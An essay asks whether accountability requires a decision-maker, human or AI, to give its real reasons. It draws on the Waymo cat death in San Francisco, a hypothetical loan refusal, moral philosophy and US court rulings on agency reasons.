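# Accountability by explanation: must a decision-maker be able to reconstruct its reasons?

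## What does it mean to hold someone accountable by asking for reasons?

Accountability means being open to demands from others over what one did, whether for reasons, repair, correction or punishment. The word comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens traces it to Norman England, where in 1085 William I required property holders to give a count of what they owned. Today it is citizens who expect to call those who govern them to account.

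Answerability is the part of accountability that obliges someone to give their reasons when asked. Parents and courts rely on it every day. It is less clear whether a decision-maker who cannot give reasons escapes accountability, and whether the reasons given must be the ones that produced the act. A dispute over a cat in San Francisco raised both questions.

### The cat and the slide

At about 11:40 pm on Monday 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi ran over a cat called Kit Kat outside Randa's Market, the Mission District shop where he lived. Waymo is a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (Axios, 2025) confirms the date, and the hour comes from witnesses who spoke to Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site. Waymo acknowledged the death three days later, saying that a cat had "darted under our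 vehicle as it was pulling away".

Two witnesses gave a different account, in which Kit Kat sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before walking under it. In December the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, released security footage that largely supports their account. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) describes the cat wandering beneath the front of the waiting taxi, then retreating towards the back as a woman named Meg Brigman crouched to coax him out. The car then pulled away and a rear tyre hit him.

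Jackie Fielder, who represents the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, said in The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025) that a human driver can get out and apologize, and police can track down a driver who flees, but with a driverless car "there is no one to hold accountable".

People arguing about the case online often posted a photograph of an old slide with the text "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The slide is usually described as IBM training material from 1979, but the evidence, which *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) collects, is thin. A Twitter user posted the picture in February 2017 (on the 17th, according to Book and Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023)) and said that it came from an internal IBM course.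 The same user later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM searched its archive and found nothing, though branch offices apparently often made materials that never reached the archive. The attribution to IBM and 1979 therefore depends on one person's word, but this doesn't affect the strength of the slide's argument.

Andy Masley disagrees with the slide in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*. Masley asks readers to imagine treating people as we treat software. A firm would kill an employee because a replacement would be half a second faster at each task. A driver whose car has cameras all around it would undergo brain surgery after hitting a squirrel, so that it never happened again. This would be monstrous, but engineers do roughly the same to computers all the time. Masley also guesses that human drivers run over 75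 to 150 times as many animals as Waymo's cars do over the same distance, and notes that many of these drivers speed off before anyone can read the number plate. On this view, punishment is a clumsy way to improve behaviour, and there is little need for it when we can modify the driver directly.

A reader of Andy Masley's blog replied, probably in November 2025, that "accountable" might instead mean able to explain the reasoning behind a disputed decision. The reader argued that a driver asked about the cat would rely on a memory that may be partly reconstructed but is "still grounded in cognitive processes that did occur", while an AI would produce a "plausible-sounding story with no connection to its actual computation". The reader did not want self-driving cars taken off the road, and acknowledged that bureaucracies can also be hopeless at explaining why they denied a claim.

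### Four senses of "accountable"

Fielder, Masley and the reader were disagreeing about more than one thing. Calling someone accountable can mean that others may punish them, that they are liable to pay, that others can correct them, or that they must answer for what they did. The cat case shows that these meanings are distinct.

One way to hold someone accountable is to punish them. When Kit Kat died, California police had no good way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation, since there was no driver to cite. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* calls this a long-standing enforcement gap. The state has since narrowed it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules that let officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. According to KTVU's *Autonomous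 vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, the notices began on 1 July 2026, and a company can lose its permit for repeated or severe violations. These measures all fall on the company, and as another commenter on Andy Masley's blog pointed out, nobody has found a way to punish the car that would frighten it or other cars.

Paying is separate from giving reasons. According to city figures in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026), San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, and the company had to pay $957,008 in fines. A parking fine is due whatever the motive for stopping, and an insurer pays for crashes in which it had no part. For Kit Kat, Waymo promised a gift, not payment of a debt, to a local animal rights organisation and did not say how much it would give.

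Masley cares about correction. Waymo confirmed that its cars have no sensors underneath, and both Zeidan and Brigman suggested adding some. Engineers could do that without punishing or paying anyone, and without finding out why this particular car moved when it did. One measure can also serve two purposes. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways starting 11 November 2026 after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, so it is a corrective measure, and presumably also an expensive one for the company.

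Waymo did answer in part. Katherine Barna, a company spokeswoman, told The New York Times that the car pulled away once the pedestrian had moved out of its path. She also said the company had left Brigman out of its first statement because it had not wanted to suggest that she was to blame. These answers concern two different decisions. People at Waymo chose the wording of the statement, and Barna could report their reasons for it. She explained the car's decision by reporting what happened just before it moved. That may be the reason it moved, but it leaves open what in the car's processing led it to go, and whether the presence of a crouching woman affected that decision.

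### An actor and a forum

In everyday use, "accountability" covers all four senses. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted a definition narrow enough to test. On his definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question it and judge its conduct, and consequences may follow for the actor. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a boss or a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, but Bovens argues that if none are possible, the actor is only supplying information.

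Explanation is central to this definition and to others. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) reviewed the competing taxonomies of accountability and found a sense of answerability at the core of each.

Bovens also separates accountability from control, which means having power over someone. Control includes orders, financial incentives and regulations, and it becomes accountability only where the actor has to explain itself to a forum. Engineers who reprogram a car control it, but they need not hear an explanation from the car or give one to the neighbours. So even if Masley is right about how easily we control computers, the slide can still be right that we do not hold them accountable.

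When a commenter objected that wiping a faulty program is more like quality control than punishment, Masley replied that quality control is what we wanted accountability for in the first place. That is a fair answer for whoever controls the program, but a weaker one for everybody else. Another commenter observed that when a firm dismisses a bad employee, the public can see that something has changed, whereas a firm that quietly adjusts its software may have changed nothing. The people of 16th Street cannot reprogram a Waymo, but they can question the company. When Mission Local asked to see the car's video, Waymo did not reply.

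Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, notes that Bovens describes settled practices, in which both sides already believe that the actor owes an explanation. Sometimes the forum believes this and the actor does not. Johnson thinks it would be wrong to conclude that such an actor is not accountable, since any actor could then escape accountability by denying that it owes an explanation. Public demands for an explanation may instead start to create a new obligation. Waymo's dealings with the Mission look like a case of this kind, since the company gave some explanations when it chose to and did not share its footage.

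Outsiders can seldom tell who in a large organisation contributed what to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Courts and regulators often respond by treating the organisation itself as the actor, as California's notices of noncompliance do. This exposes a gap in the slide's reasoning (and in Fielder's "no one"), because even if nobody can hold a computer accountable, somebody can still hold the company that runs it accountable. Masley agreed with a commenter that the car is not responsible, and called it a very visible beacon to the humans in charge. But a company that must explain what its car did needs a source for that explanation, and the reader worried that there might not be one.

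### Reasons and accounts

Suppose a human is driving instead of Waymo. She stops outside Randa's Market to pick up passengers. A woman crouches by the front of the car, then steps back. The driver pulls out and hits the cat. What are people asking for when they ask the driver why?

Someone who asks for a reason might want a normative reason, which is a consideration that counts in favour of an act whether or not anyone acted on it. The crouching woman was a normative reason to wait, even if the driver never noticed her. Or they might want a motivating reason, which is a consideration the agent acted on, whether good or bad. The driver went because her passengers were in and she was running late. Bovens asks for both when he requires an actor to "explain and justify", since motivating reasons explain an act and normative reasons justify it. An agent's motivating reasons can differ from the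 normative reasons for the same act. If an ambulance was waiting behind the driver, she had an excellent reason to move, but she may still have moved out of impatience. Philosophers disagree about which kind of reason a decision-maker owes.

Suppose the driver answers, "I checked my mirrors, the lane was clear, so I pulled out." That is her account. An account is whatever a decision-maker, or someone on its behalf, says about why it acted, so Barna's remarks to the newspaper count as well. Both are after-the-fact accounts because they were composed after the action.

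This account is plausible if it would make sense of the act to a listener, whether or not it is true. It meets that test easily because people do leave a kerb that way. It is accurate if it matches the process that produced the act, which means she checked her mirrors, saw a clear lane and pulled out for that reason. Papers on AI often call this "faithful". The account is grounded if it is accurate because the process it describes helped to cause the account. In this case, she mentions the mirrors because she remembers checking them.

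An account can be accurate without being grounded in the event it describes. Suppose the driver remembers nothing of the moment and says she checked her mirrors because she always does. If she did check, her account is true, but a friend who had often ridden with her could have said the same without being there. She would also say the same if she had forgotten to check this time, and an accident investigator is usually trying to find out whether she forgot.

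Even when a speaker is honest, the plausibility of his reasons does little to show whether they led him to act. Zeidan told The New York Times that he released his footage to raise awareness of better technology, such as sensors under cars. He told Mission Local that there had been conflicting reports and he wanted everybody to see the truth. Both reasons make sense and may be accurate, but we can't tell from his statements which mattered more to him, or whether he had thought of either before someone asked.

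### What the reader claimed

The reader used "grounded" more loosely than this, to describe a memory that keeps some connection with real thoughts even where the mind has filled in the rest. For example, such a memory can be right about the mirrors but wrong about the hurry.

The software that steers a taxi does not talk about its decisions, so the reader's AI, which gives "a similar account", is more like a language model, a system that produces text one piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it. The reader contrasted this AI with an imagined car that was "built, not grown", where an engineer could point to the line in the program behind a decision. There, the engineer would explain the decision, so the reader does not seem to require the decision-maker to explain itself, as long as somebody can give the real reason.

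With that allowance, the remark contains three claims:

1. Accountability requires an account of one's real reasons, meaning the ones that produced the act.
2. People can give such an account.
3. AI systems cannot.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. Masley in effect denies that accountability requires real reasons, so he could accept the rest of the remark without changing his mind about the cars. If people turn out to be poor at saying why they acted, the requirement counts against the human driver as well as the taxi. And if an AI system can sometimes report what led to its decision, then the driver and the machine differ in degree, and it matters how often each reports correctly and for what kinds of decisions.

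## Does a decision-maker owe its real reasons, or only good ones?

Suppose Rosa, who owns a bakery, asks her bank for a loan to buy a delivery van. Debt repayments already take half her income. A loan officer called Martin reads the application and turns it down, and Rosa asks him why.

The reader who replied to Andy Masley would want Martin to give the reasons that led him to refuse. Other people would accept reasons that support the refusal, whether or not Martin acted on them, and some would ask only that he decide well.

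### Four replies to Rosa

Martin might say that he refused the loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income, and that might be true. He has then given a good (normative) reason for refusing, which is also his real (motivating) reason. But he might say the same thing if he actually refused because of her address, since he distrusts people from her part of town. He might even have lent to others who owed just as much. Her debts still count against the loan, so the reason he gives is good, but it isn't his real one. He might instead admit that he refused because of her address, which is his real reason but a bad one. Or he might send a letter that gives no reason.

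| Martin's account | Contest the refusal | Correct a mistake | Predict the next answer | Forgive him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and real (her debts) | She can argue that her debts matter less than he thinks | She can check his figures, and a new figure may change his mind | She can expect a better answer once she owes less | She has little to forgive |
| Good but not real (her debts, when it was her address) | She can argue, but about something that didn't decide him | A new figure leaves his real objection in place | She pays off her debts and he refuses her again | She doesn't know that there is anything to forgive |
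| Bad but real (her address) | She has strong grounds for a complaint | The bank can ask someone else to decide again | She can expect the same from Martin and try another bank | She knows what she would be forgiving |
| None | She can dispute only the result | She has to guess where a mistake might be | She has to guess | She can forgive the silence, but not a reason she never heard |

Rosa can't tell whether Martin's good reason is real or invented, because she hears the same words either way. If he admits a bad reason, she can do more with it than with a good reason he made up, which favours the view that he owes her his real reasons. The two sides disagree about the invented reason, which is acceptable if good reasons are enough but wrongs Rosa if they aren't. A letter that gives no reasons is harmless only if a right decision needs no explanation at all.

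### Being open to the question "why?"

Several philosophers think that being responsible for something means being open to a request for one's reasons. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), starts from attitudes that depend on our judgement of reasons, such as beliefs and intentions. It makes sense to ask someone to defend a belief, but not a headache. In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), Angela Smith extends this to things we don't choose. Someone who forgets a close friend's birthday didn't decide to, but the friend can still ask for an explanation, because what we remember tends to reflect what we care about. So if Martin overlooked the page of Rosa's application that listed her new orders, she can ask him why, even though he never thought about that page.

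Pamela Hieronymi's work gives an argument that a decision-maker owes its real reasons. In *Reasons for Action* (2011), she describes intending to do something as settling the question of whether to do it, and our reasons as the considerations we took to settle that question. Rosa is asking what settled it for Martin. If he later searches her file and finds her debts, he has answered a different question, which is whether there was any reason to refuse.

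It is less clear what follows if Martin honestly can't answer. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite two definitions of answerability. For the legal philosopher Antony Duff, people are answerable, roughly, when it is appropriate to ask them for an explanation, while for David Shoemaker they must be able to cite their reasons. Under Duff's definition, Martin still owes Rosa an answer and has failed to give it, but under Shoemaker's he may not be answerable for the refusal at all.

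Shoemaker thinks there are other ways of being responsible, so Martin may still be responsible in one of those. *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) distinguishes them by the feelings that fit each one. An act that expresses someone's character can attract admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns their judgement, and the fitting responses are pride and regret. Shoemaker uses "accountability" only for how much regard someone shows other people, which we meet with gratitude or anger. This is a much narrower use of the word than Bovens's. If Martin treated Rosa with contempt, she can be angry with him even if he has no idea why he did it.

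A distinction in Scanlon's later *Moral Dimensions* (2008) helps with the invented reason. He argues that people's reasons for acting usually don't affect whether an act is permissible, but do affect what it means to others. Rosa's debts may make it permissible for the bank to refuse her, but Martin's distrust of her neighbourhood changes what the refusal means. So she can have good cause to resent how he turned her down even if she has no claim to the loan.

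Forgiveness depends on this meaning. Hieronymi argues in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (2001) that if nobody disowns a past wrong, it stands as a claim that the victim may be treated that way, and that an apology withdraws the claim. If Martin apologises for being strict about debts, he is apologising for the wrong thing and can't withdraw the claim, because he hasn't admitted to making it.

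### A right to an explanation

The discussion so far concerns what one person can ask of another. In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) asks what institutions owe the people under their power. One of her examples is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is executed without ever learning the charge. Another is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs because of scores from a performance model that nobody could explain to them.

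Vredenburgh argues that these people lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and challenge their mistakes. In her view, institutions that people can't realistically avoid are fair and legitimate only if people have this ability. Because it requires an explanation, she argues, people have a right to one as long as the burden is tolerable.

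Vredenburgh argues that people need more than evidence that something has gone wrong, and gives the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father and wouldn't know what to make of "red". To object, they need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant.

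This is only partly an argument for real reasons. Vredenburgh insists that explanations be true because false ones are "instrumentally useless or harmful", so people who rely on them change their behaviour and do no better. But she is mostly concerned with true explanations of rules. The bank would owe Rosa its lending rule, the case for that rule, and some account of what generally helps people to meet it. Vredenburgh doesn't think that Rosa usually needs Martin's motivating reasons.

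She gives two arguments for stopping there. First, knowing the general method can be enough for people to correct a decision, even if they don't know the details of their own case. The Australian government used an algorithm that assumed people had earned their yearly income evenly across the year, and sent debt notices to those who seemed to have received too much in benefits. Many of them had seasonal work and owed nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their notices. Second, bad motives are hard to detect in a single decision anyway. Under American discrimination law, an employer must therefore justify its practice if there is a suspicious pattern across many decisions.

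The Australian case works because a computer applied one rule to everybody, which Martin doesn't do. Suppose the bank's rule is to refuse anyone whose repayments exceed 40% of their income. That rule exists and supports the refusal, but it had nothing to do with why Martin refused. To find that out, Rosa would have to know how he treated other people with similar debts. Vredenburgh also wants institutions to provide free experts who can collect complaints and compare cases. This should help if Martin has turned away enough people from Rosa's street, but it would do little for someone he disliked because of something particular to her.

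Some of the harm is practical. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy (2022)* argues that an opaque algorithm, even a reliable and unbiased one, can undermine people's autonomy by hiding how they could change its result. Rosa needs to know whether to pay off her credit card or wait for a better year. A good reason that played no part in the decision may lead her to choose the wrong option.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) focus on how a decision is made rather than how it is later explained. They argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about. These duties govern both how decision-makers treat evidence and how they act on it, and they can be breached by ignoring available evidence or relying on morally inadmissible evidence. On this view, Martin wrongs Rosa when he bases his decision on her address, and admitting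 this in his letter would not undo the wrong. His real reasons therefore matter even if Rosa never asks for them. Whether she has a right to hear them is a further question.

*No right to an explanation* argues that people have no moral right to an explanation, at least in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. EU law requires lenders to explain automated credit assessments (Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs, 2026), but this doesn't show that borrowers already had a moral right to an explanation, since legislators can create a legal duty because it is useful.

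### Right decisions without stated reasons

Perhaps Martin sent no reason because he had none he could put into words. That wouldn't mean he decided badly. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (1985), the epistemologist William Alston distinguishes being justified in a belief, which is a state, from justifying it, which is something a person does, usually in response to a challenge. A four-year-old can be justified in believing that it's raining without being able to defend the belief. If the same holds for decisions, then Rosa can conclude from the letter only that Martin hasn't justified his refusal to her.

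Nomy Arpaly finds a moral version of this in *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets off in a canoe to turn him in. When two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says the man is white. Afterwards he feels guilty for having been too weak to do the right thing.

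In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise. His time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a fellow human being, and he acts on that without knowing that it is a good moral reason. If asked to explain himself, he would sincerely describe a failure of nerve, which would make him sound worse than he is.

Huck shows that a person can act rightly, and for the right reasons, without being able to state them. But Arpaly praises him because of the reasons he really acted on. If he had lied to the men because he hoped to sell Jim himself, there would still have been excellent reasons to protect Jim, and nobody would admire Huck for doing so. The example therefore counts against requiring people to state their reasons, but it doesn't support the idea that any good reason will do.

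Like Huck, experts often respond to good reasons without recognizing them, though they don't share his guilt. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighters, describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like a kitchen fire. He suddenly ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, but this account was false. Klein's questioning revealed that he had responded to good reasons: the room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire, and too quiet.

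Nobody would want him to have waited until he could explain himself. But intuition deserves this trust only when the expert's surroundings contain regular patterns and the expert has had the chance to learn them through feedback. Klein worked out these conditions with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist far more sceptical of experts, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). A loan officer finds out which of his borrowers repay, but never whether the people he refused would have repaid. If Martin is wrong about Rosa's neighbourhood and never lends to anyone there, he won't get the feedback that would correct him.

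Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century Chief Justice, advised a man who was about to become governor of a colony and would have to sit as a judge there despite having no legal training. Mansfield told him to decide as he thought justice required and never to give his reasons, because "your judgment will probably be right, but your reasons will certainly be wrong".

John Stuart Mill retells the story in *A System of Logic* (1843) and explains why the advice could be sound. The governor would decide from experience, without forming a general principle, so any reason he gave would be an afterthought. If the reason was bad, it would be absurd to suppose that it had produced his good decision. Mill therefore thought such a man's stated reasons were a poor guide to the quality of his judgement.

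Mansfield knew the governor and had grounds for thinking him sensible. The person who lost in the governor's court did not know him and, without reasons, could not tell whether he was wise, lazy or corrupt. Mansfield's advice also protected the governor from criticism, which served him better than it served everyone else. The advice might suit Martin's manager, who can check how years of Martin's loans turned out, but Rosa has only one letter to go on.

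### Justification in place of explanation

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) would have the governor give reasons, but not necessarily the ones he acted on. They discuss AI systems that make or inform decisions on matters such as loans and organ transplants, and they begin by criticizing the tools meant to explain these systems.

One such tool, LIME, explains a complicated model's refusal of a loan by building a much simpler model that would also have refused the applicant. The applicant then gets an explanation based on the simple model, for example that a somewhat higher income would have changed the answer. For another applicant, LIME would build a simple model with different weights. Babic and colleagues compare this to drawing a straight line against a curve, which can touch the curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. They conclude that the applicant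 gets a rationalisation instead of the motivating reason they expect.

They recommend no longer promising motivating reasons. People affected by a decision need to know whether it is justified, and normative reasons are enough for that. They point out that we trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because we trust the trials and the regulators. Understanding can also reduce trust, as it would if a perfectly transparent system for allocating organs turned out to mark patients down for driving a red sports car.

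They also draw an analogy with appeal courts. An appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is biased toward the police, but she reviews the reasons in his written opinion and doesn't try to find out what actually led him to his decision, which he may not know himself.

There is a lot to be said for this. Whether Rosa should get the loan doesn't depend on Martin's motives. If she couldn't keep up the repayments, lending her the money to make amends for his prejudice would only hurt her. A stated reason also gives Rosa something to hold the bank to, even if it is insincere. Babic and colleagues note that people who have to justify a decision must say something that others can then examine. If the bank cites her debts, and she pays them off and is refused again, it will have to explain why.

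In a footnote, Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to the appeal, but they call this an extreme exception. A judge who has taken a bribe can still write an impeccable opinion. If only the quality of the stated reasons mattered, the appeal court could let the judgment stand and treat the bribe purely as a criminal matter. The bribe seems to differ from a judge's fondness for the police only in being worse and easier to prove. This suggests that courts leave motives alone because motives are hard to establish, not because the losing side has no interest in them.

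Babic and colleagues' main example has a similar problem. A patient called Tom wants to know why he is low in the queue for a kidney. They say that we may want to insist that his race "should never enter into the decision-making calculus". Whether it did depends on how the decision was made, so someone could list many good reasons for Tom's place in the queue without settling the question.

They then imagine a queue of 100 patients. The first 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The next 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health, with Tom in 57th place. They say this order would be hard to justify, though one might try if it had come from tossing a coin. That defence works only if somebody really tossed a coin. Since Babic and colleagues allow a justification to come from the process as well as the outcome, a justification sometimes has to include the truth about what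 produced the decision. A narrower version of their position still has force, because the truth about the process need not come from the decision-maker's own account of its motives.

They also use an everyday example, in which a parent demands an explanation from a child who threw a rock at a window. They are right that the parent doesn't want to hear about the movements of the child's arm. But the question they give the parent, "why did you think that throwing the rock at the window was acceptable?", is about what the child was thinking. A child who wanted to hear the glass break needs a different conversation from one who was trying to wake somebody in a burning house. Finding a good reason for breaking the window doesn't tell the parent which reason the child had.

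So good reasons can be enough to show that a refusal should stand, provided no forbidden reason influenced it, but they are not enough for deciding what to do about Martin. His manager must decide whether to give him the next application, and Rosa whether to forgive him or go back to him. An invented reason misleads them both. Babic and colleagues accept part of this, since they say we ask about people's motives to decide whether to trust them in future. They object to asking the same about machines, which they say have no readily discernible motivations and are simply useful or not.

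### The person who signs off

According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, a bank typically feeds credit scores into a traffic-light software model that immediately approves or rejects the clear cases and leaves the unclear ones to risk analysts. Martin may therefore be looking at a software recommendation to refuse Rosa the loan. If so, he needs an explanation of that recommendation before he can explain the decision.

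Baum and colleagues illustrate this situation with a hiring manager called Herbert. His company's software recommends against April, a Black woman, because it is biased against applicants like her. The software is accredited, so Herbert has good grounds for trusting it, and he rejects her. The company kept a human in the process partly to have someone to hold responsible. Is Herbert responsible for discriminating against April?

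Baum and colleagues think not, relying on the widely held condition that people are directly responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour knows that she is flipping a switch but has no way of knowing that she is electrocuting anybody. In the same way, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her. If the software had shown him that it gave weight to her race, or to her college and postcode, he could at least have become suspicious.

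Herbert's position is worse when he disagrees with the software. Suppose he put April in his top three because of her excellent grades and her experience abroad, but the software leaves her out. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice will be arbitrary whether he follows the recommendation or overrules it. And if he followed it only when he already agreed, the company would gain nothing from the software.

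One objection is that Martin could go by track records and side with whichever of them has been right more often. Baum and colleagues reply that the records may be equally good, and that it's often hard to establish who the best applicant was. The reply is weaker for loans, because a bank learns which borrowers repay. Even so, Martin couldn't tell from a good average whether Rosa is one of the exceptions, and her application presumably reached his desk because she might be.

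Herbert needs to know the software's motivating reasons. Baum and colleagues use the term loosely, for information that helped to determine the output, and don't suggest that the software is aware of anything. They choose these over normative reasons, the considerations that really do favour a recommendation, because software makes mistakes and a list of normative reasons would hide them. Herbert also needs to know what part each piece of information played. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the software treats the bribe both as cancelling the value of April's degree and as a mark against April's integrity. If Herbert hears only that the software would have recommended her if there had been no bribe, he can't tell whether it made one of these judgements or both, and he may agree with only one.

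This is the clearest case against accepting good reasons in place of the real ones. If Herbert gets a persuasive argument for rejecting April that the software never used, he is likely to go along with the bias he was there to catch. He would do better with no argument, since he might then trust his own reading of her application.

Yet the two groups of philosophers disagree largely about whether anyone can supply an accurate account of the software, and much less about whether Herbert would be better off with one. Baum and colleagues would accept a simplified version as long as it behaves enough like the software itself, and they suggest LIME as a starting point. Babic and colleagues doubt that such tools work as claimed.

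Baum and colleagues also allow for decisions that leave no time for human review. They think that if self-driving cars turn out to be clearly safer than human drivers, it may be right to let the cars decide alone, even if nobody is then directly responsible for a particular crash. A loan decision does leave time for review. If Martin could see that Rosa's address had lowered her score, he could disregard it, assess her debts himself, and give her a true explanation when she asked.

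## What reasons do courts and regulators demand, and do such demands work?

If a government agency, rather than a private bank, had refused Rosa the loan, she could have asked a court to review the refusal, and the judges would have begun with the reasons the agency gave her. American and English judges have spent decades working out which reasons to accept from officials. Courts usually hold officials to the reasons they gave at the time, but rarely check whether the officials acted on those reasons.

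### The reasons an agency gave at the time

The American rule comes from a dispute over shares in a utility holding company, Federal Water Service Corporation. In the late 1930s, its managers bought 12,407 preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no fraud and accepted that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price. It still made them give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, because it believed that judges had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

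In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court held that earlier court decisions had not forbidden the conduct at issue. By then the Commission had a better argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation and that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. The justices accepted that Congress had given the Commission broad powers to protect investors, but the Commission hadn't relied on its experience when it made the order. They refused to uphold the order on the basis of a reason the Commission had thought of later.

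Appeal courts are more forgiving towards trial judges than towards agencies. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, the appeal court upholds it, since sending the case back would waste time. In Chenery, the justices explained that appeal judges can supply a better legal argument because legal argument is their job. But Congress had left the policy choice to the Commission, and judges who supplied a policy reason would be making that choice themselves. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds Acts of Congress on grounds that Congress never stated.

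This complicates the analogy that Babic and colleagues draw with appeal courts. An appeal judge may ignore what led to a decision only if she is entitled to make the decision herself. When someone else has been trusted with the choice, a good reason from an outsider doesn't show that the person trusted with it considered that reason.

The Commission reconsidered the case, gave new reasons and reached the same result. In 1947 the Supreme Court ruled in its favour, in an opinion by Justice Murphy. The managers still lost the benefit of their shares, although they had obtained an explanation.

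The rule mattered to far more people in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), which concerned DACA. The programme protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, and let them apply for permission to work. In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, announced that she was ending it because it was illegal. A court found her explanation inadequate and invited the department to try again. Nine months after Duke's announcement, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a new memo, adding that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as sending a message that immigration law would be robustly enforced.

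Everybody agreed that the department had the power to end DACA. The Supreme Court held that Nielsen could have done so either by explaining Duke's original reason more fully or by making a new decision and giving whatever reasons she liked. She had chosen to leave Duke's decision in place, so the justices ignored the reasons she gave that Duke had not. They found Duke's explanation inadequate because it treated the illegality of the programme's benefits as a reason to end the protection from deportation too, without saying why.

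Justice Kavanaugh thought this was an empty formality, since Nielsen could have put the same words in a new decision. He also thought the old rule was aimed at lawyers who invent arguments in court, which Nielsen, the official in charge, had not done. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". People need to know an agency's reasons early enough to respond to them. If the agency can add new reasons whenever a court finds fault with the old ones, people have to keep changing their response.

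This rule is easy to enforce because a court can compare two memos and their dates without deciding whether anybody was sincere. But it does not prevent an official from inventing a reason before announcing a decision, which is as easy as inventing one afterwards.

### Questioning officials about what they thought

American courts almost never let anyone question an official under oath about whether he meant what he wrote, though that is the natural way to find out. The leading case, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), arose after the Secretary of Agriculture fixed the rates that agents could charge at the Kansas City livestock market. The agents persuaded a trial court to let them question him about how he did it. Their lawyers asked which subordinates he had consulted and how he had studied the record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages plus thousands of pages of exhibits. They also emphasised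 a memorandum favourable to the agents that he had disregarded.

Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Court that the Secretary should never have had to answer. He reasoned that the Secretary's task resembled a judge's, and that examining a judge this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility". Two years later Frankfurter also wrote the opinion in Chenery, which held officials to the reasons they had given, although his earlier opinion had protected them from questions about whether those reasons were real.

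These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. If the losing side could question every official about every decision, officials would spend their time defending old decisions instead of making new ones. An official who has spent months on a complicated record also may not know which page convinced him. Psychologists' findings on how often people are wrong about this suggest that such testimony is less valuable than the agents' lawyers assumed. A written reason at least stays the same no matter who asks about it.

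The Supreme Court's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) set out the exceptions. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a public park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, but he made no formal findings and gave no reasons. After local residents sued, the government produced sworn statements explaining the choice. The justices called these "post hoc" rationalisations and sent the case back for the trial court to review the file the Secretary had before him when he decided.

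They added that if the file was unclear, the trial court could question the officials. Challengers need a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before they can ask about the thinking of officials who recorded their findings when they made the decision. Without such findings, questioning the officials may be the only way to learn why they acted. The Secretary could also write out his findings now, but the court would have to read them critically, since he would be writing with a lawsuit in mind.

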